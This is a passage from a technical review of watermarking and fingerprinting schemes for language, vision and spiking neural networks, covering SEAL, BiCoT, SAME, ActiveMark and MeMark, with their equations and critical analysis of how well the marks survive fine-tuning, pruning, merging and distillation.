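Δ = (Σᵢ δᵢkᵢᵀ)(C + Σᵢ kᵢkᵢᵀ)⁻¹

where C is a scaled average of kkᵀ over ordinary text. With a single anchor, this edit adds δ · q/(1 + q) to the hidden state, where q = kᵀC⁻¹k. If q is 9, the anchor gets 90% of its offset. The number q is large when the key points in a direction that ordinary text rarely uses, so the edit has little effect on most other text. The owner can also spread the edit over several layers. Embedding and reading a 64-bit signature took about five minutes.

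### Reading the bits with and without the hidden states

With white-box access, the owner runs each anchor through the suspect model and checks whether the resulting hidden state h has the larger cosine with v₀ or v₁. This is the same as taking the sign of h·(v₁ − v₀), so the calculation matches that of DeepSigns, with v₁ − v₀ as a column of the projection matrix. SEAL reads each bit from a separate hidden state, whereas DeepSigns reads many bits from the same averaged activations, which limits how many it can embed.

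The drawback is that each bit depends on a single prompt instead of an average over hundreds of inputs, but the width of the hidden state makes up for this. Suppose an anchor has a cosine of 0.2 with the right vector and 0 with the wrong one, and fine-tuning adds a random change half as long as the hidden state. In 4,096 dimensions, that change shifts the difference between the cosines by about 0.011, so the bit has a margin of 18 standard deviations. A claimant can still flip any bit by swapping the bit's two vectors, so the owner needs to commit to the key in advance.

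SEAL also has a test that uses only the model's output scores. Before releasing the model, the owner nudges the hidden states of some other facts along each secret vector and records how the scores of a few "sentinel" tokens change. These changes form the output signatures w₀ and w₁ of the two vectors for each bit. Later, the owner sends the anchor to the suspect model, multiplies the sentinel scores by each signature, and reads the bit as 0 if w₀ gives the larger result or 1 if w₁ does.

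Fine-tuning also changes these scores. To correct for it, the owner sends the suspect model a set of reference prompts and compares its sentinel scores with those saved from the original. If μ is the average change and Σ is the covariance of the changes, the corrected signature is

w′ = (ρΣ + λI)⁻¹(w + Pμ + λPw)

where ρ and λ are constants, I is the identity matrix and P removes any shift common to all the tokens. In tests on five fine-tuned models, this reduced the share of wrong bits from between 4.7% and 15.6% to at most 1.6%.

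*SEAL* attributes the improvement to compensation for drift, but the formula suggests another reason. The term with μ adds the same vector to both signatures, so it cancels out when the owner compares them. Only the inverse covariance remains, and it gives less weight to tokens whose scores vary erratically.

The output test also works only if the mark is deep in the network. When the mark was in layer 5 alone, 36% of the bits read from the output were wrong even before the model was modified. None were wrong when the mark was in layer 30. Reading the hidden states gave the correct bits at either depth.

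### How well SEAL's bits survived

The developers tested SEAL on six models with 7 to 14 billion weights: two Llama models, two Qwen models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. With white-box access, these were the average shares of wrong bits:

| Signature | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | 8-bit quantisation | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 0% | 0.63% | 0% | 0% |
| 128 bits | 0.52% | 0% | 0% | 0.95% |
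| 256 bits | 0.15% | 0% | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| 512 bits | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.09% | 0.15% |

With white-box access, the sixteen bit error rates in the table average about 0.2%. The paper's introduction gives the average as 0.95%, which is the highest figure in the table. The output test was slightly less accurate, with an average error rate of 1.21% after full fine-tuning and a maximum of 4.10% after merging. With a 1,024-bit signature, it made three bit errors after fine-tuning.

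Given such low error rates, it is strange that *SEAL* recommends claiming ownership only if every bit matches. After fine-tuning, the output test misread one of 64 bits in three of the five models, so this rule would have missed three real copies. Allowing one wrong bit would have caught them, and the chance of an accidental match would still be 65 in 2⁶⁴, or about 4 in a billion billion. The paper does suggest adding an error-correcting code, which would have much the same effect.

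Some of the attacks were weaker than they sound. The fine-tuning attacks changed only layers 5 to 10 by default. The merging test combined 70% of the marked model with 30% of a fine-tuned version of it, which had probably kept the mark too. A mark survives this more easily than a blend with another company's model, such as the one in the Rio case.

In a harder test, the attacker knew which layers the owner had edited and fine-tuned only those. The hidden-state reading still had no errors, and the output test had an error rate of at most 3.1%. However, this attacker did not know the anchors and only continued ordinary training. Later layers can adapt to produce the same answer from a different hidden state, so a model can keep its knowledge of Paris without keeping the original hidden state, although *SEAL* argues otherwise. The developers also did not test reordering the hidden units, which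 would make the mark unreadable until the owner restored the order.

The mark also affects the model's performance. Across 15 language tests on three of the models, scores differed from the unmarked model's by an average of 2.2 percentage points with a 64-bit mark and 5.8 with a 512-bit mark. On MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, the gaps were 4.5 and 9.7 points. *SEAL* describes the effect as negligible, but few developers would accept a loss that large in a model they were about to release.

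### Marking the directions a model needs

SEAL's secret vectors are random. In March 2026, Ding and colleagues proposed choosing the directions according to how much the model depends on them. Their scheme, Functional Subspace Watermarking, reads the hidden state r of the last token in a prompt, at a layer halfway through the network. It uses two matrices:

F = E[ggᵀ]

C = E[(r − a(r))(r − a(r))ᵀ]

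Here g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to r, and E is an average over sample text. For a direction u, uᵀFu measures how sensitive the loss is to moving r along u. The function a(r) applies simulated damage, such as random noise, missing entries or a projection onto fewer dimensions, so uᵀCu measures how far compression tends to move r along u.

The scheme looks for directions with high sensitivity and little movement, which means a large value of

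λ = uᵀFu / uᵀCu

Setting the derivative of this ratio to zero gives the generalised eigenvalue problem

Fu = λCu

whose solutions are the candidate directions, each with its own λ. Suppose one direction has a sensitivity of 4 and a movement of 2, and another has a sensitivity of 3 and a movement of 0.5. Their ratios are 2 and 6, so the second ranks higher although the model is less sensitive to it.

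Simulated compression provides little evidence about fine-tuning, so the argument that the mark survives fine-tuning relies on F. Near the end of training, moving the hidden state r a small distance t along u raises the loss by roughly ½t²uᵀFu. If the sensitivity uᵀFu is 4, a move of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02. If it is 0.04, r can move ten times as far for the same increase in loss. Training that keeps the model accurate should therefore disturb the sensitive directions less.

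This argument has two weak points. It assumes the later layers stay fixed, but full fine-tuning changes them too, and they may compensate for a large shift so that it doesn't raise the loss. Also, a shift that raised the loss on the old training data may lower it on the new data.

Moving the hidden state along the most sensitive directions to embed the mark also does the most harm to the model. Ding and colleagues therefore skip every direction whose λ exceeds 60% of the largest, and take the top 16 to 64 of the rest as the columns of a matrix U. They compute z = Uᵀ(r − m), where m is the original model's average hidden state, and assign each bit a secret vector b in this smaller space. Training pushes b·z above a margin for a 1 or below its negative for a 0, much as in the captioning mark of 2020. A further loss term keeps z close to its original values on ordinary text.

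The method holds few bits. With up to 16, the model's quality stayed roughly constant, but with 32 or 64 its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from about 6 to over 150. The bit accuracies in the main tests are all multiples of 12.5%, so those signatures evidently had eight bits. These are the numbers read correctly:

| Model | LoRA fine-tuning | 4-bit quantisation | Pruning |
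|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

An unrelated model would match at least seven of eight bits about 3.5% of the time, which is far too often to justify an accusation. Ding and colleagues instead rely on a detection score, the average of b·z over all the prompts and bits, with the sign reversed for bits that should be 0. After LoRA fine-tuning, DeepSeek-7B still gave all eight bits correctly, but its score had fallen from 3.75 to 0.66, while LLaMA-2-7B's had risen slightly, from 6.09 to 6.78. One of the five models therefore lost over 80% of the signal after a very common kind of modification, which is hard to reconcile with the theory.

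The false-alarm formula assumes that unmarked models score zero on average. Four of the five scored close to zero, but Qwen2.5-7B scored 1.37. Marking also degraded some models more than others. Perplexity rose from 5.3 to 5.9 in LLaMA-2-7B but from 60 to 77 in DeepSeek-7B, which also lost seven percentage points on a test of common-sense reasoning.

Ding and colleagues write that their scheme is more robust than existing ones. However, they compared it with two earlier schemes for language models only on the quality of the models before and after an attack, and did not report whether the earlier marks survived. None of the attackers tried to locate the marked directions. An attacker who knew the method could probably estimate these directions, because they depend on the model and public text, and only the vectors inside the small space they span are secret.

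### Drawing digits towards a secret vector

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (Lu, Li and colleagues, May 2026) introduces BiCoT, a scheme that hides a mark in the hidden states of this text. They chose the reasoning because it tolerates changes better than the final answer does. Across three models and four sets of questions, 26.5% of answer tokens made the correct answer markedly less likely when deleted individually, compared with only 0.2% of reasoning tokens.

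Within the reasoning, they look for structural anchors, which are tokens whose hidden states have an unusually strong effect on the final answer. In arithmetic problems these are mostly digits. The remaining tokens are called control tokens. Training draws the anchors towards a secret vector v and keeps the control tokens perpendicular to it, with the loss

(1/T) Σₜ [Mₜ‖hₜ − v‖² + (1 − Mₜ)(hₜ·v)²]

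Here T is the number of tokens, hₜ is a token's hidden state scaled to length 1, and Mₜ is 1 for anchors and 0 for control tokens. For vectors of length 1, ‖hₜ − v‖² equals 2 − 2hₜ·v, so an anchor perpendicular to v has a penalty of 2 and one perfectly aligned with v has a penalty of 0. Lu and colleagues say that v defines a secret subspace, but a single vector defines only one direction, and the mark carries no message.

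They also present the training as a two-level optimisation. The inner level finds the vector of length at most ε that raises hₜ·v the most when added to hₜ. That vector is always εv, so this level amounts to adding a fixed vector along v while training the model to keep writing the right text.

In a sample of about 25,000 tokens, the median cosine with v was 0.98 for the anchors, which are digits, and close to zero for tokens at least three places after one. The token immediately after an anchor, which was not kept perpendicular to v, had a median of 0.96. At a cosine of 0.98, everything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7 has to fit into the component perpendicular to v, which is about a fifth as long as the hidden state. The model still lost only 0.8 percentage points on MMLU and at most 5.4 on any of 15 tests. But the secret direction v is poorly hidden from a thief who has the weights, because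 the hidden states of nearly all digits point towards it.

The owner checks for the mark through the probabilities that an online service reports for likely next tokens. As in SEAL, the check relies on sentinel tokens, in this case 130 whose scores respond strongly to v. The verifier has to cope with models whose hidden states have drifted since release, and does so in three steps:

1. Subtract each sentinel's saved baseline score from its score in the suspect model, and take the median of these deviations as an estimate of the drift.
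2. Subtract the drift, and discard any sentinel whose deviation is far from the rest.
3. Compare the remaining scores with the pattern that v should produce, and combine the results from many responses.

If fine-tuning shifts every deviation by the same amount, the median shifts by that amount too, so subtracting the median cancels the shift. Lu and colleagues prove that such a shift cannot raise the false-alarm rate, assuming that an unmarked model's scores follow a normal distribution. Real training shifts some tokens more than others, so the verifier also discards outliers. Without the correction, the probability that a marked example scored higher than an unmarked one fell from 1.00 to 0.88.

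At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the verifier detected the mark in 99.6% to 100% of cases after fine-tuning, 98.3% after merging and 94.6% after 8-bit quantisation. These attacks were very mild. Full fine-tuning used about 80 examples over ten steps, and LoRA used about 60 over 15 steps. The merging test added random noise to the marked model instead of merging it with a second model. One attacker knew how the scheme worked and stopped the model from writing digits, but the verifier still succeeded 98.5% of the time because the mark is in the hidden state before the model picks a token. Lu and colleagues did not test an attacker who has the weights and trains the digits away from v.

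The verifier also needs the probabilities of the 40 most likely tokens. According to Lu and colleagues, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek provide at most 20, and Alibaba provides at most five. A thief can also stop providing probabilities altogether. Lu and colleagues reply that this would inconvenience customers whose software depends on them, but a thief may well accept that. SEAL's output test has the same problem, since it requires scores for particular tokens that may not be among the most likely.

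### A second vocabulary

*SAME* (Song, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) puts the secret at the model's input. A language model first looks up each token's vector in a list. The owner makes a second, secret list with a random vector for every token, then trains the model to answer correctly whichever list the prompt uses. A prompt in the secret vectors is noise to an unmarked model. The owner reads the mark from the model's written answers, so it is not strictly a feature-based watermark, but feeding in the secret vectors requires access to the model's input layer.

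In the simpler of two checks, the owner uses the secret vectors to ask questions that the model has learned to answer with a special marker word. The marked Qwen3-8B gave the marker word every time, even after Song and colleagues fine-tuned it for other tasks. The other check asks new questions. The model was 68% accurate at judging film reviews as positive or negative, but only 56% accurate on yes-or-no questions and 28% on four-choice exam questions, barely better than guessing. An answer in the right format is still some evidence of the mark, since an unmarked model scored 0% on the film reviews.

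Two published removal methods, applied without the secret list, damaged the secret vocabulary only when they also damaged the model's normal answers. A third attack trained the model on deliberately disturbed inputs. Afterwards, the model answered a secret question about iPhones and Android phones with a remark about the sum of two numbers, and its normal answers had also become repetitive.

### Where the distilled models started

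A distillation test shows whether a mark survives extraction only if the student model starts from unmarked weights. If the student starts from the marked weights, the test is a form of fine-tuning.

SEAL's student model already carried the mark when the developers trained it on the outputs of a larger or fine-tuned teacher. With white-box access, at most 0.12% of the mark's bits were wrong. This is useful evidence about whether a mark survives when someone downloads a marked model and improves it with another model's help, but not about whether it survives extraction.

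Ding and colleagues do not say which weights their student models started from. They ran all their experiments on a single graphics processor, which could not have trained a 7-billion-weight model from scratch, and the distilled LLaMA-2-7B had exactly the same perplexity as the marked one. The students therefore almost certainly started from trained weights, probably the marked ones. Even so, the owner could read only five of the eight bits in LLaMA-3-8B and six in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, though seven in LLaMA-2-7B and all eight in DeepSeek-7B. An unrelated model would match five or more bits by chance about 36% of the time.

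Those figures are also favorable to the method, because Ding and colleagues tried five subspace sizes for each model and chose the one whose detection score held up best after the attack. LLaMA-2-7B kept 96% of its score with 16 directions, but only 37% with 32 and 62% with eight. Mistral-7B kept 84% with 64 directions, but with 16 the score changed sign and only two bits were correct. An owner has to choose the size before knowing what a thief will do. Their guarantees also don't cover a student model that is free to rearrange its hidden states, as one with fresh weights would be.

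Lu and colleagues report no distillation test. Song and colleagues ran one, training a separate, smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, on ordinary answers from the marked model. When they prompted it in the secret vectors, it produced nonsense, in one case repeating the same fragment of computer code. They give only a couple of examples and no detection rate, but acknowledge that the mark did not transfer reliably. Similarly, copies of image classifiers trained only on the original model's answers did not reproduce its internal marks.

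### Tracing a model without a mark

An owner may not need a mark to show that one language model descends from another. Fingerprinting methods compare features the models already have. *SEAL* compares its own method with several of these on the task of telling six models derived from a given original apart from six unrelated ones. With white-box access, SEAL and two of the fingerprints, HuRef and REEF, did this almost perfectly. REEF compares the two models' internal representations. With access only to outputs, SEAL still separated the models perfectly, while most of the fingerprints did little better than chance.

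Functional Network Fingerprinting, from January 2026, also identifies derived models without embedding anything. Such methods do not reduce the model's accuracy, and an owner can apply them to models released years ago. *SEAL* objects that a fingerprint identifies a family of models but cannot establish who owns a particular one. This is only partly right, since the original's release date often shows who had it first. A multi-bit mark is more useful when an owner has given the same model to several customers and one of them leaks it, because a different signature in each copy lets the owner identify which customer's copy was leaked.

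## Marks in reusable vision and spiking networks, 2025–2026

People often download a pretrained network for the features it has learned. They replace its output layer with one for their own task, then train either the new layer alone or the whole network. Replacing the layer removes any mark in the original outputs, but a mark in the hidden layers may remain. ActiveMark, from October 2025, marks large vision models for this kind of reuse. MeMark, from August 2026, does the same for spiking networks, whose units communicate in pulses.

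### What a new output layer removes

Suppose a classifier with a thousand classes computes its answers as W f(x), where f(x) is the output of the hidden layers, and someone replaces W with a nine-row matrix for sorting product photographs. If the owner trained the original model to put a trigger image in class 417, that test no longer works because the new model has no such class. But if the new user trains only the new layer, f(x) stays the same for every input, and the owner can still read a mark in the activations. That mark may not survive if the new user also trains the hidden layers.

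As early as 2017, Uchida and colleagues reported an encouraging result for weight marks. They embedded 256 bits in a network trained on the 101 categories of Caltech-101, then retrained it on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The watermark loss rose from 0.006 to 0.016, but every bit could still be read correctly.

A mark in the features can also show up in the new layer's answers. *SSL-WM* (2022) trains a vision network to give almost the same features to every image that contains a secret pattern, so a classifier built on those features tends to put all such images in one class. In *ArmSSL*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that this tight cluster is easy to find, and a published detector flagged all 64 networks that they marked this way. They instead make the features of a patterned image perpendicular to those of the same image without the pattern. The new classifier's confidence then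 shifts when the pattern appears, and the owner tests for this shift on about 200 pairs of images. The mark remained detectable in ten new tasks after full fine-tuning and after 85% pruning, and none of 64 unmarked networks tested positive. However, the mark carries no message, so the test can show only that it is present.

### How ActiveMark chooses a block

ActiveMark tests its watermark on CLIP and DINOv2. Both are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them in a stack of similar blocks. Each model turns the image into an embedding, a list of numbers that a new output layer can use for tasks such as classification or segmentation (labelling every pixel).

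Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few activations in the later blocks of both models are far larger than the others and stay nearly constant from one image to the next. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP greatly reduced its accuracy, but setting them to their average values made almost no difference, so they act as constants that the model needs. Chistyakova and Pautov reasoned that the block where these activations first appear strongly influences everything after it, and so should be a good place for a mark.

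ActiveMark has five steps:

1. Run 100 images through the model and average the five largest activations in each block. Choose the first block where this average jumps, which is block 12 in CLIP and block 18 in DINOv2.
2. Pick 1,000 ImageNet photographs as triggers and give each one its own random 32-bit message.
3. Feed the first channel of the chosen block's activations and the message into a small network, the encoder, and replace that channel with the encoder's output.
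4. Run the altered activations through the remaining blocks. A second small network, the decoder, turns the resulting embedding into 32 bits.
5. Train the encoder, the decoder and the later blocks together, leaving the earlier blocks unchanged.

The training loss is

L = ‖q − q̃‖ + λ‖m − m′‖

where q is the original model's embedding, q̃ is the marked model's, m is the message written and m′ is the message read. The first term keeps the embedding useful for other people's tasks. Embedding took 35 minutes on one graphics processor.

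To check a suspect model, the owner uses the encoder to insert the messages again and measures how well the model's later blocks carry them to the decoder. The model doesn't store the messages, so the 32 bits don't identify an owner as a 32-bit signature would. The unmarked original is an important control because its later blocks are similar and might also carry part of the message.

### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

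Marking CLIP's early blocks failed, with about half the bits wrong at blocks 1 and 2. At block 11, about a third were wrong. At block 12, an average of 0.14 bits out of 32 were wrong, and after fine-tuning for segmentation, 98.3% of the images still yielded their message with at most four errors.

These results support marking a later block, but not necessarily the first one with very large activations. After fine-tuning, block 13 did just as well, at 98.0%, and block 21 reached 94.5%, but block 14 reached only 61%. Such uneven results from neighbouring blocks suggest that chance differences between training runs also matter.

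The developers dropped the choice of block from their next scheme. Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, insert the message at the model's input, using noisy copies of the trigger images, and train the whole model. The table compares the two schemes on DINOv2. It gives the share of trigger images that passed, normally with no more than five wrong bits:

| Model tested | ActiveMark | RandMark |
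|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify products | 99.8–100% | 87% |
| Fine-tuned to classify pets | 84.2% | – |
| Fine-tuned to segment food photographs | 99% | 75% |
| 20% of weights pruned | 100% | 100% |
| 40% of weights pruned | 49.5% | 100% |
| Independent: DINOv2 with registers | 0% | 0% |
| Independent: CLIP | 0% | 0% |

Fine-tuning changed every layer and lasted ten passes through the new data, which makes it a realistic test of reuse. For the fine-tuned models, the developers report pass rates rather than bit accuracies, but a passing image has at least 27 of its 32 bits right. ActiveMark survived fine-tuning better than RandMark, but RandMark survived pruning better without relying on unusually large activations.

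The separation from the two independent models in the table looks perfect, but both are easy cases. DINOv2 with registers is a separately trained variant, and CLIP is a different model. A harder test would use the unmarked DINOv2 and versions that other people have fine-tuned from it.

Chistyakova and Pautov also calculate that a copy has less than a one-in-a-million chance of scoring below 750 out of 1,000 images. But their own copy with 40% pruning scored 495, so the calculation evidently applies only to changes like those they used to estimate it. That score is also below 600, their cut-off for ruling out independent models, although an unrelated model seems unlikely to score that high, since both of those tested scored zero.

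### Reading bits from a firing threshold

Units in a spiking neural network send each other brief pulses, called spikes, which can use less energy than exchanging continuous values. Each unit stores a charge, called its membrane potential, that rises with incoming spikes and leaks away over time. When the charge reaches the unit's threshold, the unit fires a spike and resets.

Earlier protections for these networks work through the model's outputs. *SpikeTimer* (2026), for example, gives full performance only to users who supply an authorised token in the right time slot. *MeMark* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) instead puts a multi-bit mark in the hidden units.

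The owner draws a secret random input and a random signature, then picks a random unit and time step for each bit. Training pushes the unit's charge v above its threshold θ for a 1 and below it for a 0. The scaled distance is

m = (v − θ) / 0.5

and the watermark regulariser is the cross-entropy between the wanted bit and σ(m). Suppose the threshold is 1, the charge is 0.7 and the owner wants a 1. Then m is −0.6, its sigmoid is 0.35 and the penalty is 1.04. Raising the charge to 1.2 reduces the penalty to 0.51, and the unit now fires. The distance is essential for training. When Riaño and colleagues trained on the spikes alone, about half the bits stayed wrong, because a spike doesn't show how far the charge is from the threshold.

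To read the mark, the owner runs the secret input and checks whether each chosen unit would fire at its chosen time. The network's firing thresholds turn the charges into bits, a step for which DeepSigns needs a secret matrix.

Riaño and colleagues compared MeMark with a learned projection in the style of DICTION. They used each method to embed 32 bits in the same small recurrent network, with the same secret input and amount of training. Both methods recovered every bit. MeMark raised the model's loss by 0.223 and the projection raised it by 0.238.

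MeMark and the projection differed more when the secret input was absent. Readings on other inputs agreed with the signature 51.6% of the time for MeMark and 57.5% for the projection, compared with 50% expected by chance. Reading MeMark's charges through a trained projection raised agreement to 71.5%, which supports the earlier concern that a learned projection can itself supply part of the signature. The projection also required storing 917,504 weights, while a 64-bit MeMark key for a much larger model takes up about 1.6 kilobytes.

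### Tests on SpikeGPT

The largest test used SpikeGPT, a spiking language model with 215 million weights. Riaño and colleagues made 20 marked versions, each with its own 64-bit signature. In preliminary tests, the best match for an unrelated key was 50 bits, so they required at least 51 matching bits for a key to pass. Random guessing would reach that threshold about once in a million attempts. None of 30,000 new random keys passed on any of the 20 marked models or on the unmarked one.

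| Change to SpikeGPT | Average matching bits | Range | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 of 20 |
| New output layer | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 of 20 |
| Fine-tuning, 200 steps | 58.3 | 53–61 | 20 of 20 |
| 90% pruning | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 of 20 |
| 8-bit quantisation | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 of 20 |
| Reordered units | 32.6 | 28–38 | 0 of 20 |
| Reordered units, order restored | 59.4 | 55–62 | 20 of 20 |

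MeMark can also put an optional second mark in the model's outputs. After Riaño and colleagues reset and retrained the output layer, 50.7% of the output mark's bits were wrong, while the hidden mark was unchanged. The hidden mark was guaranteed to survive if the layers below the output layer stayed fixed. In the small recurrent network, they also trained those layers for a new task. Some of the hidden mark's bits changed at first, but all were correct again by step 200.

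The pruning result is weak evidence of practical robustness, because pruning raised the model's loss from about 5 to 46. A model that guessed evenly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8, so nobody would want the pruned copy. Oddly, none of the 1,280 bits flipped, perhaps because the pruning mostly harmed parts of the network that the marked units do not depend on. The fine-tuning test is more informative, but it lasted only 200 steps.

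Riaño and colleagues restored the order of the units by matching their responses to ordinary inputs, much as AWA does. The repair also worked when they duplicated every unit and shuffled the result. As a control, which the other repair studies lacked, they aligned an unrelated small network in the same way, and 53.1% of the bits were still wrong. This is some evidence that the alignment does not create a false match, though they tested only one unrelated network.

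The mark also worked in spiking networks for images. Five of the six had no wrong bits, and the sixth had one wrong bit out of 16.

### Committing to the key before release

As with DeepSigns, a claimant who picks the key after seeing the model can make any network appear marked. With MeMark, this takes no training. Riaño and colleagues inspected an unmarked network, chose units and bits that already matched, and got a match on all 32 bits.

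They therefore accept a claim only if the owner committed to the key before releasing the model. The commitment is a timestamped hash of the key, the marked model, the owner's identity and a release identifier.

This rule doesn't stop someone from registering a huge number of keys and waiting for one to match, a risk that Riaño and colleagues acknowledge. If each key has a one-in-a-million chance of matching a given model, a claimant with a million keys could expect about one match. A judge could require more matching bits or limit the number of keys per release.

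The owner must also keep the last unmarked version of the model private. In a test on a small network, an attacker who compared that version with the marked one raised the share of wrong bits from 12% to between 25% and 29%, with almost no loss of performance. Owners should therefore mark a model before they first publish it. ActiveMark's tests started from public copies of CLIP and DINOv2, so anyone could make the same comparison with those models.

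### What keeps a hidden mark stable

ActiveMark attributes its stability to the choice of layer, while MeMark emphasises a fixed reference for reading each bit. MeMark picks units at random from many layers and still works, so a specially chosen layer is not always necessary. RandMark's results suggest the same for vision models.

The evidence for a fixed reference is stronger. Riaño and colleagues tried reading bits by comparing ordinary activations with their mean or median. After only 100 steps of training on the model's normal task, these reference values had moved by 0.28 and 0.26 per unit, so an owner would have had to remeasure them. A firing threshold stays fixed unless someone changes it. ActiveMark has no such built-in reference, and its decoder relies on the embedding staying similar enough after fine-tuning.

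Thresholds are not more stable against every change, though. When Riaño and colleagues cut all the thresholds to an eighth, MeMark had 7.5% of its bits wrong and the DICTION-style projection had 25.6%. When they made the charges leak four times more slowly, MeMark had 15.3% wrong and the projection had 0.9%. Both changes noticeably harmed the model.

Embedding a mark for longer also seems to help it survive fine-tuning. With 1,200 embedding steps, one SpikeGPT key fell from 53 matching bits to 45 under fine-tuning, but with 2,000 steps it fell only from 59 to 56. This fits the earlier argument about margins.

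ActiveMark retrained whole models for new tasks, so it provides better evidence that a mark survives normal reuse. MeMark provides better evidence that a match is meaningful, because it fixes its signature in advance and tested thousands of random keys. No one has compared the two on the same network, and to read bits, MeMark needs thresholds that ordinary vision transformers do not have.

### Copies trained from the outputs

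Neither scheme's mark has been shown to survive distillation. Chistyakova and Pautov define distilled models as copies, but they tested only copies made by fine-tuning and pruning. Riaño and colleagues trained a new network on the outputs of a marked one until it performed almost as well, with a loss of 2.447 against the marked network's 2.442. In the new network, 53.1% of the hidden mark's bits and 43.8% of the output mark's bits were wrong. Riaño and colleagues exclude such copies from their claims for MeMark and leave survival under distillation and extraction to future work.
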